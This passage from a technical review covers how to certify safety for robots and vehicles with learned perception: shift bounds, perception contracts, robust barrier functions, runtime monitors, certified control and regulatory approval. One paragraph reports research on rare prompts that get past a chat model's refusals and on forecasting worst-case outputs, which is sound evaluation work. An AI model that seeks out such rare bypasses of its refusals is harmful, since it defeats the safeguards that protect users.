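They suggest treating $\beta$ as a tuning parameter when its value is unknown. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the share of safe runs from 92% to 96% and lengthened the average drive from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds. This is a sensible way to make a vehicle more cautious, but a certificate based on a tuned distance holds only if the real shift happens to be smaller than that distance.

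Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new environment or, if there are none, from pooled data from the most similar environments they have seen. Pooling is reasonable for a ward whose conditions fall between those of two familiar wards, but much less reasonable for a ward with glass walls when no earlier ward had them.

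Better statistics cannot remove the need for information from outside the laboratory. Suppose one ward is exactly like the test hall and another has glass doors that the robot cannot see. The laboratory data are the same for both, so any formula that uses only those data must give both wards the same distance from the test hall.

The hospital could, however, collect some of the missing information before the robot arrives. Observers could record 3,000 randomly chosen crossings on the ward while a member of staff pushes a trolley along the robot's planned route. If every crossing fits a condition from the tests, the hospital can be 95% confident that new conditions make up at most 0.1% of crossings. If the conditions also occur as often as they did in the tests, it can be at least 90% confident that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.2%. This costs far less than 3,000 trials with the robot,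 and a near miss with a trolley harms nobody. But the observers would have to record everything that matters to the robot, including the grip of the floor, and people may walk differently around a robot than around a colleague.

### Small distances and rare failures

Whether a distance is small depends on the failure rate in the certificate. A total variation distance of 0.001 doubles a limit of 0.1%. If the certified limit were one failure in ten million crossings, the same distance would multiply it by 10,000. With a limit that low, the testers would have to rule out a new condition that occurs once in a million crossings, which no plausible comparison of two data sets could detect.

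*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests, except that about one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get past its refusals. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. Removing such prompts from the test distribution would change it by a total variation distance of only one in a hundred million.

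Schwarzer and Niekum examine a method for forecasting the worst case in deployment from test results. Testers score how close each input brings the system to failure, fit a line to the highest scores and extend it. For the delivery robot, this would mean extrapolating from the trials with the smallest clearances. The forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Using real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word in the worst case. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In the example they illustrate, the forecast was too low because the smaller set of prompts contained too few of the worst ones, even though both sets came from a random split of one pool and the distance between the distributions was therefore zero.

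Their remedy is to train the system so that its worst cases follow the line. This reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for a simulated agent that must avoid rare traps on a grid. The training changes the software, so a robot trained this way would need a new certificate.

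## Can safety be guaranteed from a limit on perception error?

The methods so far treat the delivery robot as a single black box, but its makers usually understand parts of it well. They can measure how hard it brakes, and engineers may have written the rule for when it brakes. Often only the perception software is too complex to analyse. The makers can then prove that the robot would be safe if it perceived everything correctly, and calculate how much perception error the proof allows.

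Suppose the robot drives at $v$ = 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still. It reacts after $\tau$ = 0.1 s, brakes at $a$ = 2 m/s² and must keep a clearance of $c$ = 0.5 m. With perfect perception, it must react when the person is still at least this far away:

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + c = 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.7 \text{ m}.$$

If the perceived distance is never wrong by more than 0.1 m, the robot can safely wait until it perceives the person at 1.8 m, because the true distance is then at least 1.7 m.

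In poor light the error might rise to 0.4 m. A person the robot perceives at 1.8 m may then be only 1.4 m away, and the robot may stop 0.2 m from them. The proof about braking is still correct, but its premise no longer holds. To allow for the larger error, the makers could have the robot brake at a perceived distance of 2.1 m, or limit its speed to 1.7 m/s.

### What the makers must know

The proof can treat the perception software as a black box because it uses only the size of the software's errors. But the makers must know the robot's motion and decision rule well enough to analyse them. On a wet floor with half the grip, the robot needs 2.2 m to stop, so it would hit the person even if it perceived the distance exactly.

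The decision rule must also be safe even with perfect perception. The driving model PlanT 2.0 would fail this requirement, because it did badly on blocked roads although it received the exact position of every object. The argument also doesn't work for an end-to-end network, because it has no intermediate estimate whose error anyone could limit.

### Perception contracts

The permitted error depends on the situation. When the person is 4 m away, the robot can misjudge the distance by a metre without harm. At 1.7 m, it must not overestimate the distance by more than 0.1 m, though an underestimate only makes it brake early.

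A perception contract specifies, for every state, which perception outputs keep the system safe. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the idea. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such contracts from the equations of motion, the controller's program code, a set of states that the system never leaves with perfect perception, and recorded pairs of true and perceived values. They proceeded in four steps:

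1. Divide the states into cells. One cell might contain all cars that are 0.9 to 1.2 m to one side of the lane's centre and point 12 to 15 degrees away from its direction.
2. In each cell, fit a linear formula $Az^* + b$ that predicts the typical perceived value from the true value $z^*$. This accounts for any constant bias.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the closest perceived value that would make the controller steer out of the safe set. The permitted radius $r$ is just below this distance.
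4. Check the result against the controller's actual code with a program-verification tool.

The contract then allows every perceived value $z$ with

$$\|z - (Az^* + b)\| \le r.$$

If every output meets this condition, the system never leaves the safe set. Nobody can prove that a large vision network always meets it, so the team measured how often it did. They call the share of outputs inside the contract its precision. If the measured share is $\hat p$ in $N$ random images, the true share is, with confidence $1-\delta$, at least

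$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 300 images per cell and 90% confidence, the subtracted margin is 0.062. This formula is cautious. If all 300 outputs were inside the contract, it would give a lower limit of 93.8%, while the exact binomial calculation gives 99.2%. But the 90% confidence applies to each cell separately. For the limits to hold in all 160 cells of the finest grid together with 90% confidence, the margin would have to be 0.111.

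The main experiment used a simulated electric car that drove at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide and located the lane with LaneNet, a widely used neural network. On the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%. But the controller acted ten times a second, so at 90% precision about one output per second would fall outside the contract. The proof would then no longer apply, though the car might still stay in its lane. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe.

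Precision was close to zero when the car was in its safest position, centred and pointing straight ahead. The proof required that the car's deviation never grow, and a car with almost no deviation needs almost perfect perception to meet that requirement. When the proof required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the low values around the centre disappeared, but those for cars far from the centre and at a steep angle remained. A crop-row robot, which hits the plants if it strays 0.38 m from the middle, produced a similar pattern under the stricter rule. Perception that is good enough for safe driving can therefore appear to fail if the safety property is stricter than necessary.

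### Estimating where the true value lies

A perception contract starts from the true state, which the system does not know while running. An inverse perception contract instead starts from the perceived value and gives a region that should contain the true one. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a neural network to produce this region as an ellipsoid. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true value and also large ones, because a large enough ellipsoid would always contain the true value but be useless.

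In a test of the method, a real four-rotor drone had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors only inside a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 cm at the pad. The inputs were 5,000 perceived positions, with the true positions of the drone and the pad for comparison. If the ellipsoid was too large to fit in the box, the drone flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all ten attempts, whereas a version that acted on its first measurement failed in nine out of ten. Ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure probability of up to 26%.

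If the ellipsoid contains the true position, the drone is guaranteed to switch off its motors inside the box. A statistical theorem limits how often the ellipsoid misses the true position, but the limit is looser for larger networks. This network had about 10,000 parameters and only 5,000 training examples, so the limit is probably too loose to be useful.

The practical evidence is a separate test in which the ellipsoid did not contain the true position in 0.19% of measurements. Sun and colleagues report about 300 measurements, but a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the reported rate and count are inconsistent.

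### Barrier functions with an allowance for error

If engineers know a limit on the perception error, they can build it into the controller. A control barrier function is a safety score $h$ that is zero or higher in safe states, like the score in a barrier certificate, but here the controller uses it to choose commands. Let $a(x)$ be the rate at which the score changes by itself in state $x$, and $b(x)\,u$ the change that command $u$ adds. The controller may use any command for which

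$$a(x) + b(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero, so the score is allowed to fall quickly far from danger but not at all at the border.

This requires the true state $x$, and the controller has only an estimate $\hat x$. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore make the condition stricter. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the command must satisfy

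$$a(\hat x) + b(\hat x)\,u - \epsilon\,(L_a + L_\alpha + L_b\|u\|) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)),$$

where the three constants $L$ limit how fast $a$, $\alpha(h)$ and $b$ can change with the state. The last term makes large commands more costly, because their effect is harder to predict when the state is uncertain.

The condition is simple for a robot that can change its speed instantly. Suppose the score is the distance to a person minus 0.5 m, and it may fall by at most its own value per second. If the robot perceives the person 1.5 m away, it may approach at up to 1.0 m/s with perfect perception, 0.9 m/s with an error of up to 0.1 m, and 0.6 m/s with an error of up to 0.4 m.

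The method's inputs are the equations of motion, the score, the three constants and the error limit. It guarantees that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe, as long as the error limit holds and a suitable command always exists. Dean and colleagues also derive the largest error that each state can tolerate, which helps a maker decide where to collect the most training images.

The team tested the robust controller on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier controller let the Segway leave its safe range, but the robust one kept it inside. Both controllers had the same results when a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a camera.

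In that second test, the robust controller assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the largest actual error was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, though the guarantee did not strictly cover the run. The team had also only estimated the constants $L$ from a grid of points. Engineers often let the controller violate the condition at a penalty when it finds no suitable command, and this version does not strictly guarantee safety either.

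### Correcting perception while driving

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, correct the controller's input and leave the controller unchanged. They estimate a set of possible true states from a perceived value and give the controller the most dangerous one. If the delivery robot perceives a person at 1.8 m and the true distance could be from 1.4 to 2.2 m, the controller receives 1.4 m and brakes immediately.

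The method needs a controller that is safe with perfect perception, a set of safe states, a measure of risk and recorded pairs of true and perceived states. The car then stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The condition about commands is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a vehicle 10 m ahead also brakes hard enough for one 15 m ahead. It is doubtful for steering. Suppose the car could be either 0.9 m left of the lane's centre or 0.8 m right of it. Steering right corrects the first position, which is riskier, but takes the car further from the centre if it is in the second.

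The team tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. They combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The data were 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

With perfect perception, all 54 scenarios were safe. With the real perception software, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe. The scenarios that the car completed took 2.8% longer on average.

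In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the logs contained true states outside the estimated set. The theorem would lead us to expect failures in such cases, but this may not be the whole explanation. In separate test data, 8.8% of true states were outside the set, so some of the drives that became safe probably had true states outside it too.

The results also depended strongly on the controller. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with the simplest steering controller, 12 with another and six with the third. Controllers may differ in how much error they tolerate, and they steer the car into different positions, so the camera takes different images. An error limit that holds for one controller may therefore not hold for another, even with the same perception software and fog.

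### Finding the permitted error by simulation

When the equations are too complicated for a proof, testers can find the permitted error by trial. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) start with a black-box simulator in which the quality of perception is adjustable. They run it at many settings and keep those where there is, say, a 95% probability that the failure probability is below a chosen threshold. Developers of the perception software can then use these settings as a requirement to work towards.

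A simple search requires many simulations. In an example where a controller balances a pendulum, the team tested 21 values of error in the perceived angle and 21 in the perceived speed. Running 10,000 simulations for every combination took 4.41 million runs. The team's own method uses the results from each setting to help assess similar ones, and concentrates on settings that are promising or still uncertain. It found most of the acceptable settings in 500 runs, about 0.01% as many. After 2,000 runs, it had wrongly accepted two settings.

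The second example was a system that detects other aircraft with a camera and steers away from them. The team described its perception by its field of view and by the probability of detecting an aircraft at distance $r$,

$$P_{\text{detect}}(r) = y_0\left(1 - \frac{r}{x_0}\right) \quad \text{for } 200 < r < 1000 \text{ m},$$

and zero at other distances. With $y_0$ = 1 and $x_0$ = 2,000 m, for instance, the system detects an aircraft 500 m away with a probability of 75%. They chose these lines to lie below the measured detection rates of two real networks, so that the simulated system would perform worse than the real ones. The threshold was a near-collision in 30% of simulated encounters, so the example demonstrates the method but does not give a usable safety level.

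This formula is a simple perception error model, a statistical description of how perception software fails. Testers can use such a model to add measured errors to a simulation. The model distorts the exact positions of simulated objects before the decision software receives them, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic camera images. Piazzoni and colleagues developed models of this kind for road vehicles.

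The model must also reproduce how misses cluster. Suppose the delivery robot misses a person in 5% of its images, takes ten images a second and drives at 2 m/s. If it misses the person in five images in a row, starting when the person is 1.8 m away, it travels another metre before it reacts and cannot stop in time. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is $0.05^5$, or about 0.00003%. If they come in runs of ten images on average, it is $0.05 \times 0.9^4$, or about 3.3%. A model that used only the 5% rate and treated clustered misses as independent would therefore understate this probability by a factor of about 100,000.

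### When perception misses a person

The strongest objection to error limits is that they do not cover missed detections. If a robot fails to detect a person in a corridor, there is no perceived distance to compare with the true one, so allowing for an error of 0.1 m or even 1 m does not help. Miao and colleagues show this kind of failure in a simulated scene in bad weather, where the perception software does not detect the vehicle ahead.

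Makers can include detection in the premise, for example by requiring that the robot detect every person within 1.8 m and locate them to within 0.1 m. That range is enough if the person is standing still. But a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 m in the 1.1 seconds that the robot needs to react and stop, so the required range grows to 3.45 m. If the robot can detect people reliably only within 2 m, it must drive no faster than about 1.1 m/s.

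This makes the objection precise but does not answer it, because someone still has to show that the robot detects every person within that range. Katz and colleagues propose instead to accept some probability of missing an object and calculate the resulting risk, but this requires evidence about that probability and about how misses cluster.

Setting a limit on perception error does not reduce the number of trials needed. If the braking calculation is right, the robot can fail only in a crossing where the perception error exceeds its limit, so showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 independent crossings in which the error stays within that limit. Testers must check the largest error in each crossing, not the average, because a single image with too large an error can be enough to cause a failure. They must also add the error in the reference data to this largest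 error.

The two-step argument makes the trials cheaper and easier to reuse. A member of staff can push the robot along its route while it records images, so nobody's safety depends on its brakes. If the makers change the brakes, they only have to repeat the braking measurements and calculation. If they change the perception software, they can run the new version on the 3,000 old recordings overnight, provided they did not use those recordings to develop it. But the recordings must show what the robot would see when it drives itself. After a change to the steering, it may approach people from angles missing from the recordings.

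### When the error limit comes from other conditions

Even a well-supported error limit applies only to the conditions in which the testers measured it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the main source of error was a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system. They trained the network with the camera's image buffer set to 1. When they increased the setting to 5, which made the images older, the share of ellipsoids that did not contain the true position rose from 0.19% to 11.05%, even though the drone, room and landing pad were the same.

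Makers can measure errors in more varied conditions, but the limit then has to cover the largest error. If the error is 0.1 m in good light and 0.4 m in poor light, a robot with a single limit must allow for 0.4 m even in good light. The added data may still be incomplete. In the correction experiment, training in 20 kinds of weather did not prevent the 12 failures.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues replace the assumption of one fixed error distribution with a range for the probability of each perception error, calculated from data in the original environment. They use the least favourable values in those ranges to find a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe. Before the system moves to a new environment, they collect data there and calculate the probability that the error rates there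 lie within the original ranges. The result is a nested guarantee that, with probability $1-\gamma$, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least $1-\beta$.

Suppose the safety calculation for the delivery robot allows it to miss a person in up to 3% of images. On the ward, the testers check 200 independent images and find two misses. If they had no prior opinion about the miss rate, there is a 94% probability that it is at most 3%. If they find eight misses, the probability is only 15%. The calculated safety level $1-\beta$ is the same in both cases, but in the second the hospital has little reason to believe that it applies.

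Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. The method requires known equations of motion, a known controller and true positions from the new environment, so the hospital would temporarily need reference equipment on the ward. The calculated confidence also holds only for the ward as it was during those measurements. If half the lamps fail a month later, the robot may miss far more people, but the hospital's figure will stay at 94% until someone measures again.

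## Can the system detect that it has left the certified conditions?

The hospital could fit the robot with a light sensor and have it stop wherever a corridor is darker than any in which the testers measured its perception. The robot would then react to the failed lamps within a second, without anyone having to measure again. A runtime monitor like this makes a conditional certificate usable, because the robot works normally while the certified conditions hold and otherwise switches to a fallback, such as stopping and calling staff.

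### What a monitor does to the failure limit

If 2% of the robot's crossings take place in a condition that nobody tested, the best limit on its failure rate is about 2.1%. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of those crossings in time, and the fallback is safe. Only 0.2% of crossings then remain exposed, and the limit falls to

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.002 \times 100\% \approx 0.3\%.$$

Testers can check the 90% detection rate by staging uncertified conditions. If they stage 29 cases and the monitor detects them all, they can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 90%. This works for dangers that the certificate excludes by name, such as glare or wet floors. Testers cannot stage conditions that nobody has thought of, so for those the 90% is an assumption.

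False alarms are a separate problem. If the monitor also raises an alarm in 5% of certified crossings, 4.9% of all crossings produce a false alarm and 1.8% produce a real one, so only about 27% of alarms are real. On a ward with 200 crossings a day, staff would respond to about 13 alarms and find a real problem in three or four. They may well start to ignore the alarms or ask for a less sensitive monitor.

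The fallback also needs evidence, because it takes over in 6.7% of crossings. If it failed in 1.5% of those crossings, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, as much as the original certificate allowed. Ruling out a fallback failure rate above 1.5% takes about 200 trials without a failure, and these must include the conditions that trigger the fallback.

### Four things to monitor

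| What the monitor checks | Example on the delivery robot | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | Light level, number of people nearby, permitted wards | A condition that nobody listed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | How much a camera image differs from the training images | A wet floor that looks dry |
| The certificate's assumptions | Whether the robot brakes as hard as the proof assumes | A loss of grip before the robot next brakes |
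| Predicted safety | The chance of a near miss in the next few seconds | Danger in scenes unlike the training data |

A monitor of the surroundings is the easiest to verify, because it compares a few measurements with fixed limits. The other three can react to conditions that nobody listed, but they are harder to trust.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call the second task out-of-distribution detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method works in general when trained only on familiar examples, because the unfamiliar inputs can be of any kind.

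One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can occur in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Total variation distance, the measure used earlier to compare mixes of conditions, gives a simple limit for any monitor:

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{uncertified}) \le \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{certified}) + TV,$$

where $TV$ is the distance between the monitor's inputs in the two conditions. If wet floors barely change the camera images, so that $TV$ is 0.1, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect at most 15% of wet floors. Better training can't raise that figure, but a sensor that measures moisture could.

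Fang and colleagues also found that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. For fully connected neural networks, a standard type, they showed that detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this is probably little help in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones. Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

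These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a useful one is still possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms, and that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. A detector might therefore recognise that the robot is in the car park, but not that a patient is in a wheelchair.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

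A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise unnecessary alarms. New posters in a corridor could trigger one even though the robot still detects everyone and brakes normally. A monitor can avoid some of these alarms by checking only the assumptions that the safety proof depends on.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, explain the idea with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety makes six assumptions:

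1. The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
2. It moves as the model predicts.
3. Its error in the distance to an obstacle is limited.
4. Its error in locating the pipeline is limited.
5. It misses no obstacles.
6. It reports no obstacles that aren't there.

The fifth assumption is irrelevant when the vehicle has detected an obstacle, and the third and sixth are irrelevant when it hasn't. (The paper's formula swaps the fifth and sixth, but its explanation is clear.) A broken assumption also doesn't always put the vehicle in danger. For example, a strong current may be harmless far from any obstacle. The probability that all the relevant assumptions hold is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe.

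Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) put this into practice in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and then combine the estimates. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If the delivery robot's monitors give a 90% probability that its perception error is within the limit and an 80% probability that the floor is dry, the result is 72%. Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent, but even if they aren't, the probability that both hold is at least 70%.

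Errors in the monitors matter more. If each monitor's estimate may be wrong by up to five percentage points, then by the paper's theorem a combined confidence of 90% guarantees a probability of only $0.85^2$, or about 72%.

The team tested the method on the mountain car problem and on an underwater vehicle, with two assumptions for each. Given one moment from a safe run and one from an unsafe run, the multiplied confidence was higher for the safe one about 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle. For the better single monitor, the figures were 70% and 80%. But in the worst of ten confidence bands, the multiplied confidence overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Squaring the multiplied confidence removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car.

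### Predicting safety from camera images

An end-to-end network often has no safety proof, so there may be no assumptions to monitor. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, instead use recent camera images and steering commands to predict whether such a system will be safe a given number of frames later. They compare a single network that makes the prediction directly with a staged design that compresses each image into a short code, forecasts future codes and judges whether the forecast scene is safe.

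The three test systems were a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical camera-driven vehicle (a "donkey car") that had to stay in its lane. The staged design did better on several, but not all, of the longer forecasts.

The predictions worked poorly as an alarm. The best overall predictor for the racing car misclassified 18% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36% at 180 frames. On the donkey car, the eight predictors missed between 25% and 41% of unsafe situations even at the shortest range, 30 frames. None of them would achieve the 90% detection rate in the hospital example.

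Mao and colleagues think it is more useful to predict a probability of safety than a yes or no. The probability must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the situations rated 80% safe turn out to be safe. For the direct image network on the racing car at 180 frames, calibration reduced the average error from 13.9 to 0.9 percentage points. The team used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error within each group of similar predictions. The bounds averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the donkey car, and held in 96% to 99% of tests, against a target of 95%. They apply to the average over a group, not to individual predictions. The team derived them by repeatedly resampling one set of recordings.

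Calibration also requires the true outcomes. The simulator supplied them for the racing car and the cart. For the donkey car, people labelled more than 10,000 images, which took 5 to 10 hours. Neither source is available while a system is in use, so an operator can't tell whether a prediction of "80% safe" is still calibrated in a new place.

The part of the software that classifies images as safe or unsafe also missed more unsafe images when they were unfamiliar. Mao and colleagues tested it on 500 forecast images per system that differed strongly from the training images. The share of unsafe images that it classified as safe rose from 0.4% to 53% for the racing car, from 0.5% to 22% for the cart and from 2.7% to 18% for the donkey car. They reduced these shares to 7%, 17% and 9% by adjusting the network until it gave confident, consistent answers to altered copies of an image. This correction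 needs no labels, but these answers can still be wrong.

The correction deals with distorted forecasts, not with new kinds of driving. Mao and colleagues expect new kinds of driving to make the predicted probability less certain and the conformal limits wider. But the method doesn't guarantee this, because the width of each limit comes from the original recordings.

### Learning from a few failures

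Another kind of warning system comes with a limit on how often it misses danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The software stores the state in which each stopped run ended, and later raises an alarm when the robot comes too close to a stored state. It sets the alarm distance by conformal prediction, using the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour. If future failures come from the same distribution as the stored ones, the system misses at most a permitted share $\epsilon$ of them on average.

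In a simulated test with 25 unsafe runs and $\epsilon$ = 20%, a drone collided in 52% of its original flights and in none of 50 flights with the warning system. The guarantee allows unwarned failures in up to about 10% of flights (0.2 × 52%).

An alarm counts as a success even if it comes in the state that the person considered unsafe, which may be too late to act. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest marking a state several steps earlier. The method also needs failures to learn from, and a robot that fails in one crossing in 1,000 would take about 25,000 crossings to fail 25 times. Testers could stage failures, provided they resemble the real ones.

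### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the fallback can still prevent harm. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs alongside a simpler one that engineers can verify. They identify a recovery region, the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe, and the system switches to that controller before it leaves the region. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar design in the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses the control laws of the older 747.

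The monitor's delay reduces the time left for recovery. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot must react while a standing person is still 1.7 m away. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm, the robot travels another 0.6 m, so the danger must be detectable from 2.3 m.

Simplex doesn't protect against perception errors if both controllers use the same perception software. If that software overlooks a person, the simple controller won't brake for them. The monitor could have its own perception, but Jackson and colleagues argue that no conventional monitor for a car can be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and also prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. For example, a simple monitor might brake when more than 10% of laser measurements come from nearby objects. It could then miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view, but with a much lower threshold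 it would brake for snowflakes. Telling a motorcycle from snowflakes takes software that may be too complex to verify.

### Making the controller supply the evidence

Certified control, the design that Jackson and colleagues propose, makes the main controller prove that each action is safe. The controller can use any software to find the evidence, and a small monitor only has to check it. To drive straight ahead, the controller submits a selection of laser measurements, which the scanner has digitally signed so that the controller can't invent any. The monitor checks three things:

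- every measured point is further away than the car's stopping distance;
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

Each measurement shows that the laser beam travelled freely to that point. If the gaps between points are at most 10 cm, for example, no solid object more than 10 cm wide and 10 cm high can be within the stopping distance. The controller may leave out measurements of snowflakes, because enough points remain between them. If it wrongly leaves out those of a fallen branch, the gap is too large and the monitor rejects the action.

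The team tested this on a one-tenth scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted a clear path through the confetti and rejected one where the controller had filtered out the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the team proved the monitor correct by hand.

The check has its own gaps. It can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, so the evidence may indicate a free path where there is none. The stopping distance is also an assumption, and it would not hold on a wet floor. The design also needs a controller that can justify its actions, but an end-to-end network normally produces only a steering command.

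### When stopping is dangerous

Certified control intervenes whenever the controller fails to supply good evidence, even if the action was safe. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable when the software has failed, but admit it becomes a problem when the intervention is risky. Emergency braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision even when the road ahead is clear. Handing control to a human is not a simple solution either, because people become less attentive when they supervise a machine for a long time.

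The delivery robot could stop in a doorway that an emergency team needs. Stopping can also work worst in the condition that triggers it. If the robot detects a wet floor only by braking poorly on it, its fallback is to brake on that same floor. Slowing down in any corridor where cleaners are scheduled to work would be safer, if the schedule is correct.

A drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low. Feldman and colleagues also suggest handing over to a person, or switching to a backup mode that steers the drone towards states recorded in safe flights. Each fallback works only under certain conditions, and testers need to show that those conditions hold when the alarm goes off.

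### Checking a fresh sample from operation

Operators can also measure how well a system is doing by checking a random sample of its current work. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, applies this to power grids. A grid should keep working if any single line fails, but calculating the effect of every possible failure takes too long to repeat after each control decision. Operators therefore use a fast approximation to decide which failures they can skip. After each decision, Manoharan's method adds a check in four steps:

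1. Give every possible line failure a danger score with the fast approximation.
2. Draw a random sample of the failures and run the full calculation on each.
3. Use the sample to find a score below which, with 90% confidence, at most 15% of the failures would overload another line.
4. Run the full calculation on every failure above that score, and skip the rest.

The guarantee holds however much the grid has changed, because the sample comes from its current state and the only randomness is in the draw. If the approximation is poor, the method runs more full calculations. Even if the sample shows no overloads, it must contain at least 15 of the failures the method would skip, since $0.85^{15}$ is just under 10%. In the experiments, the minimum is 27, to correct for choosing among eight sample sizes.

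Manoharan tested the method on three simulated grids. When conditions changed on the largest, which has 1,354 connection points, 67% of the failures skipped under a score limit based on past data would have caused an overload. With fresh samples, the figure was 1.1%, using 47% of the computation needed to calculate everything. In stressed conditions on this grid, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of the failures that would have caused one, so a monitor using only the scores would have missed nearly all of them.

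In another test, a controller that minimised cost without considering line failures raised the share of dangerous failures from 30% to 61%. The old score limit then let through 16.6%, just over the permitted 15%. Fresh sampling kept the figure at 4.3%, but meant running 84% of the full calculations.

A hospital would need a much stricter limit than 15%. Checking the robot's failure rate directly would be slow. If staff reviewed 20 random crossings a day with reference equipment, they would need 150 days without a failure to support the 0.1% limit again. A large deterioration would show up sooner. If the failure rate rose to 5%, three days of reviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

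Checking perception is faster. In the earlier example, the robot may miss a person in up to 3% of images. Each morning, staff could check 99 randomly chosen images of people from the previous day. If the robot missed nobody in them, staff could be 95% confident that its miss rate for that day was at most 3%. The random draw justifies this limit even if the images aren't independent. But staff must be able to identify everyone who was there, which may require an overhead camera where the robot's own images are too dark.

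The grid operator gets the results before acting on them, but the hospital's morning check covers only the previous day. If the lamps fail at noon, the robot works in the dark until the next morning's check, unless its light sensor stops it first.

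## What do regulators require besides laboratory tests?

Road-vehicle law already requires physical tests, documents, audits and monitoring of vehicles in service. The most detailed official text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), covers driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. A national authority assesses each vehicle type and grants or refuses "type approval".

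### What an approval states

Once the authority is satisfied with the evidence, the remaining risk is legally "deemed to be acceptable for the entry into service". The maker remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. Approval therefore allows the system to enter service but does not quantify its probability of failure.

The system must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The maker chooses the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. The maker must also describe the uncertainty of its results, but the regulation sets no confidence level.

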